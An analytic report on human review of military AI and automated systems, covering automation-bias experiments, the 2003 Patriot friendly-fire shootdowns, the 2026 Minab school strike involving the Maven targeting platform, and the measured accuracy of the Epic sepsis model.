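In the invented example with 10,000 vehicles, the recogniser marked 585 as military, of which 90 were. Suppose a reviewer looks at every marked vehicle, catches 80% of the false positives and rejects 20% of the correct reports.

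| | Software alone | Software and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles reported | 90 | 72 |
| Civilian vehicles reported as military | 495 | 99 |
| Military vehicles missed | 10 | 28 |
| Precision | 15% | 42% |
| Recall | 90% | 72% |

The reviewer removes 396 false positives, adds 18 false negatives and does not recover the 10 vehicles that the software missed. Precision rises only because the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong reports than of the correct ones. Rejecting half of each kind at random would halve recall and leave precision at 15%.

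This review does more good than harm unless a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false positive (396 divided by 18). For software that detects roadside bombs, where a miss might be 99 times as bad, the same reviewer would make things worse.

A reviewer's performance can also change when the software's does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better software cuts the false positives in the example from 495 to 240, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only half of them. Then 120 get through, up from 99. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) therefore argues that the evidence for trusting a military system has to include how well it performs with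 people.

### Following wrong advice

The fire-alarm experiment that Kuntz cites comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). All 26 participants followed the robot's directions to an exit at the back of the building, although a nearby doorway had exit signs. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the robot had stopped moving for some participants before the alarm, and a researcher had told them it had broken down. But each person made only one decision, and might reasonably have assumed that a university would not lead its volunteers into a fire.

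*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with half of the first answers.

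When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 online did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy in the trials with disagreement fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it was worse than guessing. The loss across all trials was roughly half as large, because people almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

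Reversing an answer was less foolish than these figures suggest. Participants could not check the symbol again, got no feedback and, in the online experiment, rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Even a perfect robot would have disagreed with them about four times in 12 trials, compared with six for the random one, a difference few people would notice. Participants reversed their answers almost as often for a machine that showed its opinion in a text box (65.1%), which is closer to what a military analyst would use, as they did for a humanoid robot (67.9%).

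In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

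People with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The probability peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, since some of the advice was correct. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, because even without a time limit they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

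### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

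The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An army that overstated its testing might therefore mislead cadets more than it would mislead civilians.

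West Point's training could plausibly explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the experiment can't confirm this because people weren't randomly assigned to the training. The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and were better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52%.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 Australian officer cadets acted as gunners protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each 20-second film clip, a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had text labels like those of an image recogniser, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions, even for the last 27 cadets, who saw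 blurred footage. But the first 54 cadets made only about 100 decisions per type of label in each of the two sets of clips, and the last 27 made half as many, so an effect of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

The cadets made many errors of their own. In the clearer footage, with a wrong label on screen, they had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly when a figure in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when the figure held an oddly shaped camera. This means they usually shot the person with the camera. The researchers estimated that a correct label would not have helped.

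The largest military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. They were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the researchers, reports that more detailed information closed the gap.

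This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust a machine more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a lower approval rate may mean fewer wrong strikes, fewer correct ones, or both. Soldiers could also trust the AI less than they trust an officer and still trust it too much. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

In an experiment reported in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a robot's advice was about as persuasive as a human's after cadets had worked with one or the other for three months. The 62 American cadets did command exercises with their adviser, then had to choose between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives in an imaginary scenario. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 48% of the cadets with a human adviser and 49% of those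 with a robot changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again.

The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so the cadets' changes of mind were not errors. Some cadets may also have changed their minds only because they were asked again, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered three times without advice. Still, a commander whose judgement shifts with each new recommendation is less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

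People seem to defer most when they can't check the answer for themselves, which may explain the apparent conflict between these experiments. The drone participants had to rely on a fading memory, while the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and the Australians could watch the stranger's hands. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools but seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. If the ability to check matters, a reviewer who sees the image behind a report should catch more errors than one who sees only a name and a score, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

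### Rejecting correct advice

Distrust of a machine's output can also be fatal. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

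In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a person switched answers. Their 516 cadet trials are about as many as the design would produce in all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the total seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with would then count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

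People may also accept advice only when it fits what they already believe. When the footage was blurred, the Australian cadets said correct labels had harmed their decision in 24.5% of cases and wrong labels had helped it in 22.1%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that these cadets had misread the scene and welcomed the labels that agreed with them. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

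The cadets' accounts don't prove that labels affected what they did, but like the drone experiments, they suggest that people find it reassuring when an AI agrees with them. In the drone experiments, when the robot agreed with participants and they kept their answers, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random. A reviewer who reacts this way becomes more confident when both they and the software are wrong, and may dismiss a correction. Such advice could be worse than none, because a report supported by both the software and a confident analyst is likely to get less scrutiny further up the chain.

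Evidence from civilian government supports the same conclusion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. Police officers have followed incorrect advice they were free to ignore, and American judges regularly depart from advice and usually make worse decisions when they do.

### Remedies

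Training has the most encouraging results, but they come only from comparisons between people who already differed. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects what people learn, a short introduction to AI could even take soldiers from ignorance to overconfidence. An army could check this by giving the course to a random half of a unit and testing everyone afterwards.

Displaying the system's confidence has had mixed results. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which seeing the AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not improve their performance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on trust calibration. It also cites a 2022 study in which overstating an AI's confidence improved people's final decisions. Overstatement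 might help where people distrust an AI that is better than they are, but it would be dangerous in targeting, where a few points of false confidence near 99% can be the difference between a justified strike and an unjustified one.

The extra detail in the Israeli experiment reduced aversion, and *Black Box Warfare* reports that participants evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater acceptance reduces errors only if the recommendations are good, and a detailed explanation can make a wrong target look convincing.

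Holding people responsible for their decisions seems to reduce automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, and that reducing operators' mental load also lowers the bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites similar evidence on accountability but adds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on the machine. If an army makes analysts answerable for each target but also triples the number they review, the extra workload might therefore cancel the benefit.

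Designers can also make users stop and think. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose tools that prompt operators to reflect on their reasons or give them grounds for doubt. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which interventions that encouraged analytical thinking reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring people to think for a period before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request.

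In the drone experiment, participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer and had to rate their confidence in it before the robot spoke, yet most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. More time therefore probably helps little unless people can also examine something further, such as by taking a second look at the image. Any pause also has to be hard to skip, since staff bypassed warnings before the strike on a school in Minab in 2026.

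### Short sessions and imagined stakes

Most participants in these experiments were civilians, and most of the military ones outside Israel were cadets rather than experienced targeting staff. No lives depended on their answers. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the 2026 air war on Iran, which in theory left just under three minutes for each. A reviewer in that campaign could have seen more recommendations in a day than any of these participants saw in total.

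Participants may be careless because the stakes are imaginary, which would exaggerate automation bias. The frequent errors in these experiments probably have the opposite effect, because they give participants far more reason to stay alert than a fielded system that is right 98% of the time would. In the drone and aircraft tasks, the advice was right or wrong at random, and the Australian clips had as many wrong labels as correct ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend setting the AI's reliability at 80% in future experiments, which would be more realistic but would still make errors common.

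The aircraft experiments could not test what happens when software fails to raise an alert and the user therefore does nothing. This error matters most when people search long videos, for example for roadside bombs.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation around them. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even an unbiased operator would pass on its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn mention one such practice, defaulting to automated settings, among the Patriot crews who accepted their system's misclassification of friendly aircraft in 2003.

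## Accident reports: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab school strike of 2026

Accident investigators start from a death and work backwards through whatever led to it, so they can follow an error through commanders, procedures and databases. But their reports can't show how often such errors occur, because nobody investigates strikes that hit the right building and few people investigate mistaken strikes on empty ones.

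British and American officials investigated the American Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, and their main findings are public. But the Patriot's software was built for military use and had no machine learning, so its failures are better evidence of how crews work with an automated classifier than of how a learned model goes wrong. The American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab involved Maven, which at the time included a commercial language model. The Pentagon has not released its findings on that strike, and most of the details come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

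### A missile defence that met few missiles

The Patriot, made by the defence company Raytheon, uses radar to find and classify objects in the sky, and its computer works out how to intercept them. The crew can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically. The US Army began developing it in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft. It became more automated as its role expanded to include shooting down missiles, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which draws on the official inquiries.

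In the first days of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed the missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence, killing both people on board. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes in *Machine Failing*. (Brookings dates the shootdown to 22 March and Ding to 23 March.)

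Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. That answer should have protected the Tornado, but the Patriot crew received none. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed the Tornado's failure to answer among the causes. Brookings says it is also possible that the battery's receiver failed instead.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. The British inquiry concluded that the crew therefore lacked the widest possible picture of the airspace around them.

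Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. Ding attributes the shootdown to "ghost tracks". When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The system recommended firing, and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes.

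The army had sent its Patriots to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required the batteries to work largely on their own. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that the batteries might have had to counter. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile attack. A system that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

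The army had chosen automation for heavy missile attacks, in which reacting too slowly would be the main danger. Once American and allied aircraft controlled the air, the main danger was firing on friendly aircraft, and the crews were in no position to question the system's output. The change in base rates does not explain everything. Ghost tracks depended on the distance between radars, so placing batteries close together could raise the false-positive rate itself.

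Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, or 25%. Dividing the three incidents by 41,000 sorties gives about one in 14,000. Neither figure is the Patriot's error rate. The 25% leaves out the friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and correctly left alone, and it includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. The one-in-14,000 figure includes many flights that presumably never came near a Patriot. Both figures leave out mistakes that ended harmlessly. These seem to have been common, since Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near the batteries.

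After the war, the military upgraded the software, adjusted the controls and changed the rules for firing. Under a later army manual that Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. In that mode, the system still detects and tracks targets, but a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use manual or automatic mode but typically use automatic.

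This rule protects a friendly aircraft only if the software classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003 the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so under the new rule crews would usually still have left both to the automatic mode. Preventing a repeat therefore depends mainly on better classification.

Manual control might not have saved the F/A-18, since a person approved that shot. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the army study the incidents, wrote in 2017 that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails. More oversight may therefore help little unless operators also have time and a separate source of information, both of which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

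### How a school stayed on a target list

The Minab strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The school's building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The error that led to the strike began about ten years earlier.

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, and separate entrances that appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

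In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises this account from the Los Angeles Times. Analysts reviewed the building several times after it went into the database, but nobody updated its entry.

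The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. One of the Washington Post's sources thought the school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say which of them was responsible, and that may help explain why the entry was out of date.

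The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Newer pictures alone would not necessarily have helped, because the old ones should already have raised doubts. Someone had to compare those old pictures with even earlier ones and change the label.

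Accounts differ on how the building was labeled. One of the Washington Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two. Later reports describe the entry as that of a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility. The school would be a false positive in each case, but confusing it with a nearby depot would be a different mistake from relying on an old entry.

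Three sources told CNN that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets repeatedly prompted officials to re-verify outdated intelligence and that officials ignored the prompts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

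A decision to bypass a warning looks much worse once it has led to a disaster. If most targets on the list carried the same warning, it would have been little help to commanders in deciding which sites to check first. The Decoder notes that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so old entries may well have been common. None of these reports gives the number of targets that carried a warning.

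Even so, checking them all might have been feasible. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried one and each took an analyst two hours to check, the work would take 1,200 hours, or one week for 30 analysts. By comparison, the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike.

Reviewers would normally check each planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to former military leaders interviewed for Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor in March 2026. An optional process called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started the process.

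Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). The missiles hit at about 11:20 in the morning, by most of the accounts that Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, collected from witnesses and Iranian media. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles on the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three on the whole compound. Human Rights Watch had concluded earlier, on 7 March 2026, that the weapons were highly accurate guided munitions and had not strayed off course, so they probably hit where their planners had aimed them.

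Figures for the dead vary by source:

| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | Not given separately |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April, cited by Airwars | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor said that his count of 156 dead, which includes a six-month-old fetus, replaced an earlier total of 168. Some reports may have described all 168 as children, which would explain the highest figure in the table. Airwars's count of 157 is the firmest minimum, because its researchers identified each victim by name. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students, although many reports describe the building as a girls' school. The Iranian news agency ISNA reported that boys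 had their classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above.

### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

A Pentagon official explained in March 2026 that Maven combines radar, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to do it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with its help, and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Reporters disagree about how much Maven contributed to the strike on the school.

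In March, Albergotti cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts for missing the new walls and entrance, and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. Albergotti wrote that the military would have chosen the base years in advance as a fixed target, whereas AI mostly helped it find unknown or moving targets. He thought AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

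The Washington Post described a larger role for Maven in the campaign as a whole. Its sources said Maven had suggested targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But a former senior defence official warned the newspaper against concluding that Maven or generative AI was involved in this strike, because the site had probably been on a list for years.

Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation linked the old data to the software. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then recommended it as one of the first day's targets, and some Central Command staff trusted the software's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to work on target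 lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

The March accounts and Bloomberg's agree that people failed to correct an old record, but differ on whether Maven's recommendation changed how anyone used that record. Planners might have struck the site without Maven, since a naval base is an obvious target and the record was wrong before any software processed it.

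Maven may still have made the consequences worse by moving the site up the target list. When the war began, the school announced that it was closing and called parents to collect their children. Many parents told reporters that they had 30 minutes or less before the missiles hit, according to Airwars. A day later, the building would probably have been nearly empty. If Maven's ranking was the reason the site was hit on the first day, the false positive killed far more people as a result. But planners could have decided to strike a naval base on the first day regardless of the ranking, and none of the published accounts establishes which happened.

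A recommendation based on an old record can also make that record look better supported than it is. An officer who sees a database entry for a naval facility and a recommendation from Maven to strike it may think that two sources agree, although Maven may only have repeated the entry. This would be a form of automation bias and would fit Bloomberg's account of misplaced confidence, but Bloomberg's sources did not describe what individual officers thought.

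Albergotti's suggestion that AI would have caught the mistake is plausible only if someone had set up the software to look for it. If Bloomberg is right, Maven recommended the site as a target anyway. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

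None of these accounts involves a hallucination. Albergotti reports that Maven used Claude to scan and summarise documents, and nobody has said that Claude invented anything about the school. A better language model would therefore not have prevented the strike unless it had also searched outside the database.

### The unpublished inquiry and the changes at Central Command

The military knew early that it had probably hit a school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Cohen's sources said analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week of the strike. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation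 replaced that stage. Another source said both could have been done at the same time.

An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it, and the official said the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years. The Associated Press (2026) noted in July that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. Senators demanded the full report in a US Senate letter of 13 July 2026, and in another of 24 July they questioned how a school had come to be on lists of verified targets. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. They had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

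Until the Pentagon publishes them, outsiders can't compare the leaked accounts with the evidence. The leakers may have reasons to emphasise one cause. Intelligence staff might prefer to talk about the warnings that commanders bypassed, and commanders about the data they received. Several news organisations agree about the old record, which makes that part more credible, but some of them may have relied on the same officials.

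Secrecy also makes it harder for the military to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what service members said in interviews, although commanders who were still planning strikes could have used it. In the meantime, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, sent his forces a memo on 26 May saying that protecting civilians was part of "Every target nomination. Every strike. Every engagement", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that later in the year Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

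Using AI to check targets makes sense if the software can consult sources other than the target database. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. In Minab, such a check might have found the school. Software that only read the existing entries more quickly would still identify the site as a naval facility.

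A new alert would also have to be more useful than the old ones, or harder to ignore. An alert that there is a school at the target's coordinates gives a commander a much more specific reason to stop than an alert that an entry is old. But people still have to act on the alert and record the result where the next planner will see it.

Other decisions have removed checks of this kind. Bloomberg reported that no specialists in civilian harm assessed the Minab site before the strike, and it linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. In *From Promise to Peril*, Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue more broadly that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has reversed decades of progress on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and that this has contributed to more civilian casualties. A specialist might also have missed the school, as earlier reviewers did,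 but looking for schools and clinics is a large part of what these specialists do.

### Explaining the accidents

Researchers have long disagreed about why such accidents happen. According to the theory of normal accidents, they are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that parts interact in ways nobody expects and a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Fast-moving faults require central control, while unexpected ones require decisions by people on the spot who understand the system, and no organisation can fully provide both.

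According to the more hopeful theory of high-reliability organisations, some organisations run dangerous technology safely for years because they train their people well, defer to experienced operators and learn from small failures. Its supporters point to the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers.

Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they mostly look at what happens after the military has put a system into use. He traces accidents back to how contractors developed the software, often decades earlier. The Pentagon has typically used a "waterfall" process, in which developers settle the requirements first, then design, build and test the system. The soldiers who will use it give most of their feedback near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. This can leave them with confusing controls, unforeseen faults, and known faults that never get fixed.

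| Explanation | Facts that fit in the Patriot cases | Facts that fit in the Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and tight coupling | Ghost tracks from neighbouring radars; about a minute to decide | Databases that did not share updates; more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
| Organisational discipline | Inexperienced crews; approval without scrutiny | Warnings that commanders bypassed; no assessment by civilian-harm specialists |
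| Software development | Identification faults that were already known | A tool with no link to the target database; the late replacement for that database |

The theory of normal accidents fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, because it would have been hard to discover during development that several radars could together produce a false detection of a missile. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because testers had already found that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the army neither corrected the fault nor included it in the operators' training. The Defense Science Board also found that the friend-or-foe identification had performed poorly in training exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

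Minab was not tightly coupled in the same sense. A Patriot crew had a minute to act, while the military had about seven years between the analyst's note and the strike. The rush came at the end, partly from a choice to hit so many targets on the first day. Commanders could have left doubtful sites for later, but a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile could not postpone its decision.

Organisational discipline therefore explains more about Minab than about the Tornado. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made the Patriot much safer, because they would still have had very little time or information to overrule it. At Minab, officials reportedly had warnings available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a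 neglected career field and said he could hardly find people for it as early as 2017, so a shortage of trained staff may explain some of the indiscipline.

Ding's best evidence comes from faults that were already understood. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The software's timing became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. This was a false negative, while the 2003 errors were false positives, but in both cases the developers had misjudged the conditions in which soldiers would use the system.

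He also describes the Vincennes differently from Kahn and colleagues, who say the cruiser's crew rejected correct output. The ship's Aegis combat system gave correct altitude readings for the Iranian airliner, which was climbing while the crew reported that it was descending. But the display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, or in which direction. Operators had to compare readings from different times and work it out in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

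Aegis may also have moved the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away. According to this reconstruction, crew members who asked about the old number received data on the wrong plane, so some may have accurately read out a falling altitude. When a participant in an experiment goes against a clear answer on the screen, it looks like distrust of the machine, but an operator in an accident may have misread the screen or received an answer to a different question.

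Ding's theory is weaker as a way to predict accidents. He says the Pentagon typically uses the waterfall process, so the process presumably also produced many systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. He chose the Vincennes, the Patriot and a 2017 collision involving the destroyer John S. McCain because they were accidents. Measuring how much the process raises the risk would require comparing accident rates for systems that do similar jobs but were developed in different ways.

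Ding's one success story is the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it with frequent user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several corrections within 12 hours, guided by users' requests. This shows that quick correction is possible under pressure. But it was a single operation, as Ding acknowledges, and a scheduling failure would have done much less immediate harm than a Patriot failure.

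The Minab strike fits his account only in part. He looks for faults that were known, that came from the way developers built the software, and that more training could not have fixed. The missing link between the intelligence tool and the target database meets the first condition, since in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies in the database system. It may not meet the last, because the database accepts manual entries, and an analyst trained to enter every change in both the tool and the database might have prevented the strike.

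The difference affects what an army should do when it buys commercial AI. Ding thinks commercial firms could help because many are used to releasing software in small steps and correcting it as users complain, although including soldiers' feedback in an off-the-shelf product may cost too much. Such frequent updates could have corrected the Patriot's identification faults earlier. They would have done less for Minab, where the fault was in a government record, because new versions of Maven would still have shown a naval facility until somebody changed the entry.

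## Performance records from systems in use

Calculating an error rate for a system in use requires a record of what the system reported and of what was true in the same cases. Hospitals keep both, so outsiders could check the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, an American software company, developed the model to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

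| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's recall was 33% and its precision 12%. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63; guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

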